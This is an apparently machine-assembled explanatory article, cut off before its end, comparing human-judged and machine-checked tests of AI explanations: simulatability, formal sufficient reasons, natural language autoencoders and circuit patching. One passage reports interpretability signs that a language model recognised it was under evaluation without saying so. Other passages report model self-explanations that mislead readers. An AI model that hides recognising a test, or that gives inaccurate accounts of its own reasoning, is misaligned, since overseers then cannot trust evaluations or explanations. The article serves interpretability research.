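# Human-judged and machine-checked explanations of superhuman AI systems

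## Two ways to test an explanation of a model

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained model produces the outputs it does. An explanation can be an English sentence, a list of the inputs that mattered, a map of the model's internal parts, or a formula. Researchers test explanations in two broad ways. They can show an explanation to people to see whether it convinces or helps them, or state it precisely enough for a program to check it against the model. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other, which matters more when the model is better at its task than anyone who will read the explanation.

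### What a model contains and what an explanation adds

Most AI models today are neural networks. A network takes a list of numbers that encodes an input, such as a loan application or a page of text, and passes it through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as a decision or the next word. The *weights* are the numbers that this arithmetic multiplies by. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the intermediate results for one input, so they change when the input changes.

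Anyone with a model's weights can compute every activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that no physicist or biologist has that kind of access. Yet the networks still puzzle the people who study them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, and they tie understanding to compression. A good explanation exploits some regularity, so it is shorter than the observations it covers and helps to predict new ones. Shortness alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it.

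Completeness alone isn't enough either. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that an explanation with perfect fidelity and completeness would equal the model. A printout of all the weights is faithful and complete, but it doesn't tell a rejected applicant why the bank turned her down. In the broad sense used here, an explanation is anything someone offers as the reason a model behaves as it does. Useful explanations leave a great deal out, and a test has to determine whether what remains is good enough.

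In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg separated two qualities of an explanation. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to its reader, and *faithfulness* is how well it matches what the model computes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Researchers can see a model's arithmetic but not the reasoning behind it, so they estimate faithfulness through proxies, which can give different results on different tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

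### The two standards

*Human-centric interpretability* makes people the judge. It matters which people: Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, define interpretability relative to a "target entity", which might be an expert, a group, an idealised user or even another AI. In the weaker version of the standard, readers compare the explanation with their own sense of a good reason, and it passes if enough of them approve. This measures plausibility. In the stronger version, readers use the explanation to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, and researchers compare the predictions with what the model really does. This measures *simulatability*, for which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a formula:

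utility = P(correct prediction, with the explanation) − P(correct prediction, without it)

The explanation passes if the difference is reliably above zero.

In *verifiable interpretability*, a formal algorithm checks the explanation, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone understands or likes it. Someone first has to turn the explanation into a *specification*, an exact statement of a property and the set of inputs for which it should hold. The algorithm then checks whether the model itself meets the specification. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) formulates this task as deciding whether a property P(F, z) of the network F holds for all inputs z in a set X. The explanation fails if there is even one exception. A successful check yields a *certificate*, a guarantee that the property holds for every input in the set, including inputs nobody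 has tried.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises Jacovi and Goldberg as arguing that only faithfulness can do without human judgement. That is the appeal of the formal standard, but a certificate establishes only the property in the specification. Many methods in use fall between the two standards. For instance, they test an explanation on a sample of inputs, or alter some of the network's activations and observe the effect on the output.

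### One loan decision, judged twice

Suppose a model decides whether to approve a loan from three yes-or-no facts about the applicant: a steady income (x1), a clean repayment record (x2) and a guarantor (x3). It approves the loan when x1 AND (x2 OR x3) holds. One applicant has x1=1, x2=1 and x3=0, so the model approves the loan.

The bank tells her that she got the loan because of x1. She may well be satisfied, because a steady income is a sensible reason to lend. But if x1 is held at 1 and the other two facts vary, the model approves only three of the four possible completions, because it refuses an applicant who has neither x2 nor x3. "Because of x1 and x2" leaves only x3 free, and the model approves both completions. A program can certify this by trying both.

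The notion behind this check is the sufficient reason. In the definition that Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use, a set of features S is a sufficient reason for the model's decision on an input x if

f(S from x, the rest from z) = f(x) for every possible input z.

A looser version requires only that the decision stay the same with probability at least δ when the remaining features are drawn from some distribution. The strict definition is the case δ=1. If all eight possible applicants are equally likely, fixing x1 alone keeps the decision the same with probability 0.75, and fixing x1 and x2 raises this to 1. Fixing all three facts also gives 1, but only because nothing is left to vary, so researchers look for the smallest sufficient set. For δ=1, that set is x1 and x2, since no single fact is enough.

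The prediction formula gives "because of x1" and "because of x1 and x2" the same score, although only the second passes the strict check. A reader who turns "because of x1" into a rule will expect approval for everyone with x1=1. She is right about seven of the eight possible applicants and wrong about the one who has only x1. A reader who turns "because of x1 and x2" into a rule is also right about seven, but misses the applicant who qualifies through a guarantor. With no explanation, someone who always guesses refusal is right about five, so both explanations score 7/8 − 5/8 = 1/4.

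"Because of x1" can still be true, depending on the specification and on what "because" means. If the bank never receives applications from people with neither x2 nor x3, and the specification leaves them out, then x1 alone is sufficient. The bank might also mean by "because" that the decision could have gone the other way without x1. Bassan, Huang and Katz define a contrastive reason as a set of features whose change can flip the decision. Setting x1 to 0 does flip it, and a program can certify that too. "Because" can have either meaning in ordinary English, so the person who writes the specification has to choose one.

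A certificate about inputs and outputs also can't distinguish a model that computes x1 AND (x2 OR x3) from one that computes (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3). The two models give the same output for all eight applicants but compute it in different steps. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, an account of one would be behaviourally faithful to the other but not explanatorily faithful. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at the intermediate values.

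The same problem arises with real credit data. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that give each feature its own small subnetwork and add up the results, so that a user can plot what each feature contributes. In its example from FICO HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, small changes in feature 15 or 18 can reverse a positive decision, even though a user might conclude that feature 1 alone determines it. Plotting more sample points doesn't rule out this mistake, because the samples may miss the point where another feature's contribution drops far enough to reverse the decision.

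A program can't try every case when inputs are real-valued, so it uses a verifier, software that analyzes whole ranges of inputs at once. The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that matches the applicant on the named features but gets a different decision. In *FAME* (2026), a query is SAT if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none does, so an UNSAT result certifies the explanation. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, but if it is incomplete, it may return "don't know" for a true one because its estimates of the network's range are too loose to prove it.

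The usual way to find a small sufficient set is to start with all the features and try removing them one at a time, leaving a feature out only if the verifier certifies that the rest are still sufficient. In the loan case, this removes only x3. On larger problems, the result can depend on the order of removal and may not be the smallest sufficient set. Each query to the verifier is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles every case quickly, and finding the smallest set can take exponentially many queries on a general network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) makes it practical to find explanations with no superfluous features for classifiers with 20 to 60 ReLUs, the basic switching units of a network. For larger models, the certified explanations may include unnecessary features.

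### Readable, checkable, both or neither

"Because of x1 and x2" is easy to read and a program can check it. Plenty of explanations have only one of these virtues.

A language model's explanation of its own answer is usually fluent. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which people often found such self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. A wrong answer doesn't make the explanation unfaithful, since a model can report bad reasoning accurately. Someone could extract a precise claim from the explanation and check it, but the certificate would cover only that claim.

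Conversely, a rule can be perfectly well defined but impossible for a person to meaningfully process. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions. Certified explanations can have the same problem. Bassan, Huang and Katz note the common criticism that strict sufficient reasons become too large to be informative because they require a guarantee over the entire domain.

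*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how readability and accuracy can diverge. It describes natural language autoencoders, built at the AI company Anthropic, in which one language model turns an activation into an English description and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect recovery. But their descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training. For example, when the input was a passage on Korean historical records, a description named a specific chronicle that the passage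 didn't mention. In some early runs, before the team first trained the two models on ordinary summaries, the descriptions degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction score went up.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this follows from the criterion. A description only has to carry enough information to pick out the right activation, and it can do that while misdescribing what the activation does. They want a check that could refute a wrong explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly tested for this. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. The score is also an average over sampled activations and certifies nothing, so the gibberish belongs in the last cell of the table even though its score was rising.

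| | A formal procedure can check it | No formal procedure can check it as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| **People can read it** | A short sufficient reason, such as "x1 and x2" | A language model's own account of its answer |
| **People can't read it** | A certified sufficient reason with a thousand conditions | Garbled text from an early autoencoder run |

Because all four cells are occupied, the two standards are logically independent, meaning that passing one doesn't imply passing the other. In practice, the same kind of explanation can still do well on both. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite studies in which explanations in the form of conditions helped people predict a model better than lists of importance scores did. A verifier can also handle conditions.

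### Why superhuman ability raises the question now

A model is *superhuman* at a task when it does that task better than the best people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give Go and poker as examples. A program that beats every Go champion may be unable to do anything else, while a system superhuman in general would have to beat the best people at nearly everything. Explanations become harder to judge even when a model is superhuman at only one task. Someone who knows lending can notice when the reason given for a loan looks odd, but someone reading the reason for a move that no human player would have found has much less to compare it with, and may prefer a familiar explanation to the true one.

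Formal checking seems to avoid the limits of human judgment, since a verifier doesn't need any intuition for the game. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) discusses how to evaluate models that have surpassed their evaluators. It reports that AI systems for formal mathematics are improving rapidly, but questions whether machine-checked proofs solve the problem. One objection is that people must either inspect the proofs themselves or trust the AI that wrote them. This seems too strong, because a small trusted program can check a long proof that nobody reads. The paper also objects that the specification may be wrong, which is harder to answer.

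Developers already rely on explanations they can't fully confirm. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported in May 2026 that these signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and that on seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned a test. As expected, the signs became more frequent when the researchers steered the model's activations towards the idea of a test, and less frequent when they steered them away from it. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which merely tracked how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way. Neither side can observe the model's actual belief, if it has one.

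## Human judgement as the standard

Researchers use "human evaluation" for three measurements. They may ask people to rate an explanation, to predict the model's decisions with its help, or to do a real task with it. A loan applicant who says the bank's letter is convincing has rated it. If she then predicts which of her friends the bank would turn down, researchers can compare her predictions with the model's decisions. If she changes her application because of the letter and then gets the loan, the explanation has helped her with a real task.

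Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided evaluations of explanations into three kinds in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). *Application-grounded* evaluation has real people do the real task, such as loan officers deciding whether to overrule the model. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so volunteers can replace the loan officers. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and scores a measurable stand-in for understanding, such as the number of conditions in a rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in.

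Rating an explanation and using it to predict a model's decisions both count as human-grounded tests, because volunteers can do either. But only prediction checks the explanation against the model. Suppose a bank sends an applicant a letter explaining its model's decision, then swaps the model for one that makes the same decision about her but treats her friends differently. She would rate the letter exactly as before, because her rating depends only on what she thinks of it, but her predictions about her friends would start to fail.

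Experiments with people are uncommon in machine learning research. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. These counts are approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot checks, and they leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters rated the explanations at least moderately helpful, yet 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

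### How a prediction test works

*Forward simulation* starts with a learning phase, in which the reader studies some inputs together with the model's outputs and explanations. She then sees new inputs and predicts the model's output for each. Careful experimenters withhold the explanations for the new inputs, because an explanation can give the answer away. From "The model responded to praise for the acting", she can infer that the model called a film review positive, even if she has learned nothing about how the model works.

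In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader sees one input with the model's output and explanation, then predicts the model's output on a changed input. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024), by Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, so a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

How the input is changed matters a good deal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) discusses another of Chen's examples, in which a model compares weights and concludes that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader needs to know what the model believes about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't mention. At the other extreme, changing one feature at a time can't reveal whether the explanation captures how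 features interact.

A reader who simply assumes that the model will repeat its first answer is often right, so experimenters run two phases, the first without the explanation and the second with it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability score from the previous section. Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement that was possible, and call the result *normalized simulatability gain*:

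gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A normalized gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it misled the reader. In the loan example, the reader was wrong about three of the eight applicants without the explanation, and "because of x1 and x2" corrected two of those errors. Her accuracy rose by only 1/4, from 5/8 to 7/8, but the normalized gain is 2/3.

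Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran an early version of this comparison with people in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and tables of personal data, balancing cases where the model was right and wrong so that nobody could score well just by knowing the correct answer. Clear benefits were rare. LIME, a method that lists the most influential features, helped with the tables, and a method that compares an input with a typical example helped in the counterfactual test. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

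Chen and colleagues examined how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their own answers. They measured *precision*, the share of follow-up questions on which the model gave the answer that a reader would infer from its explanation. Precision was low, and the explanations that people found more plausible weren't more precise. But the study didn't test how well readers predicted the model's answers without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

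### What people gain from a model's own explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) added the missing phase. Hong and Roth took 50 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a collection of questions that depend on unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-4 answered the questions and explained its answers. Each question had seven altered versions as follow-ups, and Hong and Roth measured how well 28 volunteers could predict GPT-4's answers to them. In the instructions, they called the model a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer regardless of their own beliefs.

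Explanations raised people's accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about fifteen more correct predictions in 700. They raised people's average confidence in their predictions much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The improvement varied with the type of follow-up, although Hong and Roth call it consistent. When the new question added relevant background, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When it contradicted an assumption in the original, for instance by replacing a king of France with a president, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still worse than a coin toss. Explanations lowered accuracy by two points on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5 and made no difference on those written by another language model. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to measure small effects reliably.

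The participants' written comments help explain the pattern. Explanations were useful when they stated a criterion that the model then applied to the follow-up. They helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't address. Some persuasive details made predictions worse. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

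### Which algorithms people can predict

People can sometimes predict an algorithm's behaviour without any explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from Twitter/X. Participants looked at a ranked feed, practised on pairs of posts with feedback, and then, without feedback, chose which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

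The researchers expected people to succeed only if an algorithm was *available* (its concept comes readily to mind), *compact* (its behaviour fits a single concept) and *aligned* (it applies the concept as the person would). Participants averaged 85% on algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the rest. They scored 79.6% on the least predictable algorithm in the first group and 61.6% on the most predictable in the second, so the two groups didn't overlap.

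Computational complexity mattered much less. People could predict a ranking by severe toxicity, which relies on a deep learning model. But they did little better than chance on a ranking by the proportion of commas, which is trivial to compute, because few people think to look at commas. The evidence is limited because the researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions and made up some rather contrived ones to fill the gaps.

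The alignment condition is the hard one for superhuman models. A chess player knows that a program's goal is to win, but she still can't predict a move that she wouldn't have found herself. An explanation would have to supply the skill she lacks as well as the goal.

A reader can also make correct predictions with the wrong account of the algorithm. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm completely or almost completely correctly. About another 8% scored at least 80% with a description that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Posts with many likes tend to have many retweets and views too, so someone could predict a ranking based only on likes while believing that it used all three. In the previous section's terms, such a description is nearly behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

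### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model in place of the human reader. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this evaluation is functionally-grounded because no person takes part. The language model's score is a proxy that someone still has to validate.

Mayne and colleagues used five language models as readers to test the self-explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some models served in both roles. The 7,000 pairs of cases covered subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and the two cases in a pair typically differed in one or two features. On average, every model's explanations improved the readers' predictions, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%.

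Any sensible explanation might produce some of this improvement, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced about nine tenths of the original gain. The self-explanations kept a small but consistent advantage, which Mayne and colleagues attribute to self-knowledge that an outside observer lacks. But the substitutes worked almost as well, so an explanation can help with prediction while revealing little that is specific to the model.

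*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared models' own written rationales with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. The table gives the range of improvement in these predictions across the three models, on 1,204 pairs of questions.

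| What the judge received | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words, in a fixed template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution results that a language model had rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
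| The most influential words alone, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of the sentence attributions, so an explanation can become easier to read but less useful. The strong result for step-by-step reasoning needs caution because much of the gain remained when the judge read one model's reasoning and predicted a different model's answers. For Llama, one of the three models, the gain fell only from 24.0 points to an average of 18.2, so most of what the judge learned was probably about the passage rather than the model.

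These numbers would be better evidence of human understanding if language models resembled human readers, but the evidence that they do is poor. The January experiment included two language-model judges as well as people. Explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two for the volunteers. The comparison isn't exact, because the judges also read explanations from models other than GPT-4. But Hong and Roth found that on the questions the volunteers had answered, a judge's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

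### How a simulator can score well without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) looks more closely at what such readers do. It replicates and extends ConSim, a 2025 test in which a language model, the *simulator*, predicts the outputs of a text classifier, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. The simulator may first see examples of the classifier's decisions and explanations of them. It then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts without further help. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier is right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so a simulator that always gives the correct label would score 0.5.

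The simulator scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. To reach 0.7, it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts misled both systems. Explanations added little. Two of the three families of explanation produced statistically significant gains for the main simulator, but these were small compared with the variation between settings.

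Poché and colleagues propose a *shortcut hypothesis*, which holds that the simulator solves the classification task mostly from prior knowledge and that the explanations change its predictions only slightly. In one example, a classifier distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described the "dentist" class with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both sets of explanations scored 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores. Explanations helped most on difficult distinctions such as anger versus annoyance, where prior knowledge was less useful.

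Poché and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little new information. The four simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not use extended reasoning. One of them showed the opposite pattern.

A before-and-after comparison offers some protection, because a simulator that ignores the explanation shows no gain however high its score. ConSim also replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator had to learn the classifier's behaviour from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues defeated this with a deliberately empty explanation that they call *classes-as-concepts*, which explains the prediction "surgeon" by citing the concept "surgeon". It doesn't describe how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it reveals which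 anonymous label stands for them, and that is enough for the simulator to predict the classifier's answers. The empty explanation outscored every real concept-based method in the test. Banning class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a synonym would reveal the same information.

In response to these failures, Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the classifier is wrong, since a simulator can't predict its behaviour there just by knowing the right answer. They also recommend adding a leakage baseline, such as classes-as-concepts, and choosing new or difficult tasks where prior knowledge is less useful. Researchers should report results separately for several simulators, preferably more capable ones, and repeat the test enough times to get a stable estimate of the effect size.

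### Plausible explanations that mislead

Average gains can hide explanations that make prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their readers make the wrong prediction after seeing it. They found this in about 15% of cases for the smallest model they tested and in 6% to 9% for the larger commercial ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

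When models predicted someone's income, misleading explanations were more common if the paired cases differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The models did not generally use such explanations to hide social bias. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

Their results also varied widely by subject, from a normalized gain of 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. An earlier paper, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), likewise found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and dataset, and concluded that people can't trust self-explanations in general.

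A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, which is part of the difficulty. *From Plausible to Actionable* therefore warns against treating a single run as proof that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by asking two of the models the same questions repeatedly. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

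Prediction tests are only a proxy for faithfulness because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, researchers have no true explanation to compare a self-explanation with. The models in these experiments also had no clear incentive to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how their results would carry over to a model that did.

### Explanations that people can act on

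The main argument for keeping people as the judges is that explanations are for people to use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible, counting only those that people wouldn't have made otherwise. A radiologist needs to know whether an AI diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, which a map of influential pixels doesn't show. A rejected applicant needs to know what she could change or dispute. European data protection law restricts automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention, but someone who can't understand the reason for a decision will struggle to contest it. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly hold that an explanation has value only if its intended users can understand it and act on it. They consider faithfulness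 usually necessary but not sufficient.

On this argument, the most direct evidence comes from application-grounded tests, which measure whether an explanation helps people make better or faster decisions, or better judge when to rely on the model. The evidence so far is discouraging. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance.

People can also act on a false explanation. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant who has a clean repayment record but no steady income and no guarantor. Her letter gives the missing guarantor as the reason. She understands the letter, finds it reasonable and gets a guarantor. The model rejects her again because it approves nobody without a steady income.

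## Testing an explanation by intervening on the model

Before sending the letter, the bank could have run its model on the same applicant with a guarantor added and seen that it still refused her. That test doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the letter convincing. *Mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a network by the algorithms its internal parts carry out, applies the same idea inside the model. Researchers change some of the activations and observe what happens to the output. This is stricter than asking readers to judge the explanation, but it falls short of proof because researchers usually try only a sample of inputs and changes.

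### Circuits and patching

A network is a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry values from one component to the next. The researcher decides what counts as a component, which may be a single neuron or something larger, such as a filter in an image classifier. A *circuit* is a subset of the components that she claims produces a given behaviour. In 2022 Wang and colleagues described a well-known example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Their circuit is for *indirect object identification*, the task of completing a sentence like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana".

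To test a circuit, researchers run the network with everything else disabled. Later parts of the network still need values from the disabled components, so researchers substitute other values, which is called *patching*. *Zero patching* sets the activations outside the circuit to 0, and *mean patching* sets each one to its average over a sample of inputs. Researchers can also copy the activations from a different input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that critics call zero patching arbitrary because those values may never have occurred in training. A good circuit could then fail the test only because patching put the network into an unusual state.

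The simplest faithfulness score is the share of sampled inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree:

faithfulness = (sampled inputs where circuit output = network output) / (all sampled inputs)

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls a circuit perfect if it scores 1. Other researchers compare the numerical scores that the network assigns to each possible answer, and allow a small difference. All these versions measure what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, and test whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. Patching only the circuit tests whether it is necessary.

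### Testing an algorithm

A faithful circuit shows which parts of the network produce a behavior, but not what those parts compute. *Causal abstraction* tests a claim about the algorithm the network uses. Researchers write a simpler algorithm with named intermediate variables and match each variable to a part of the network. They then check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

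Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair does, and compares the two results. Suppose both pairs match in one input, so the answer is yes, and the left pair doesn't match in a second input. A researcher runs the network on the first input, but replaces the activations that supposedly record whether the left pair matches with those from the second. Given the same change, the algorithm compares "no" with "yes" and answers no. If the network also answers no, the two agree on that trial. The share of trials in which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

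*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by making changes that should not affect the network's performance if the explanation is right. If the explanation is that some activations record only whether the left pair matches, a researcher replaces them with activations from another input that gives the same result for the left pair. She replaces activations considered irrelevant with those from any input. She makes all these replacements together and checks whether the network still performs its task about as well as before.

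Neither method relies on a reader's judgement, but someone still has to propose the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues observe that there is no systematic way to choose which candidates to test, and that researchers have so far proposed a few by hand. A Go player can test any strategy she can write down, but she may never think of the one the system uses to beat her.

### What a sample leaves open

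An explanation that matches the model on a thousand inputs may still fail on the next one. The choice of inputs also affects which circuit researchers find. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and it seeks stability guarantees for this reason.

The score also depends on the method of patching. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices and concluded that the scores reflect the researcher's methods as well as the circuit. The score can also rank circuits wrongly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), researchers edited circuits to create pairs of equal size, and in some pairs the circuit that reproduced the intact model less well scored better on faithfulness.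 This matters because automated searches use the score to decide which connections to keep.

### Many explanations that pass the same test

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues use a term from statistics, *identifiable*, for explanations when only one can meet the chosen criteria. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

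Starting from the algorithm didn't solve the problem. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. These methods give the same answers but compute different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of matching two candidate algorithms to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test couldn't show which one the network used.

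As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so toy networks with a single task may exaggerate the problem. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

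*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example in which several explanations pass the same test. Neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If either neuron is set to zero, the other still carries the signal, so A alone, B alone and the two together all score perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

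Changing single neurons inside the full network resolves the ambiguity. When the input is 1, setting A to zero doesn't affect the full network's output, because B is enough to produce it, but it does change the output of the circuit containing only A. The same argument rules out B alone. Some ambiguity therefore comes from weak tests, and richer interventions can remove it. They don't always succeed, since the 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed interchange interventions.

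*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which appeared valid.

For language models, the evidence conflicts on whether different circuits for the same task are interchangeable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues arguing that one task can have several structurally different faithful circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same for Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. It also finds that the different circuits do the same job and are interchangeable. If that is typical, the choice between them matters little. But *Explanation Multiplicity* tested its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. How common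 alternative circuits are may also depend on the input. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), they were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### When the mapping is too flexible

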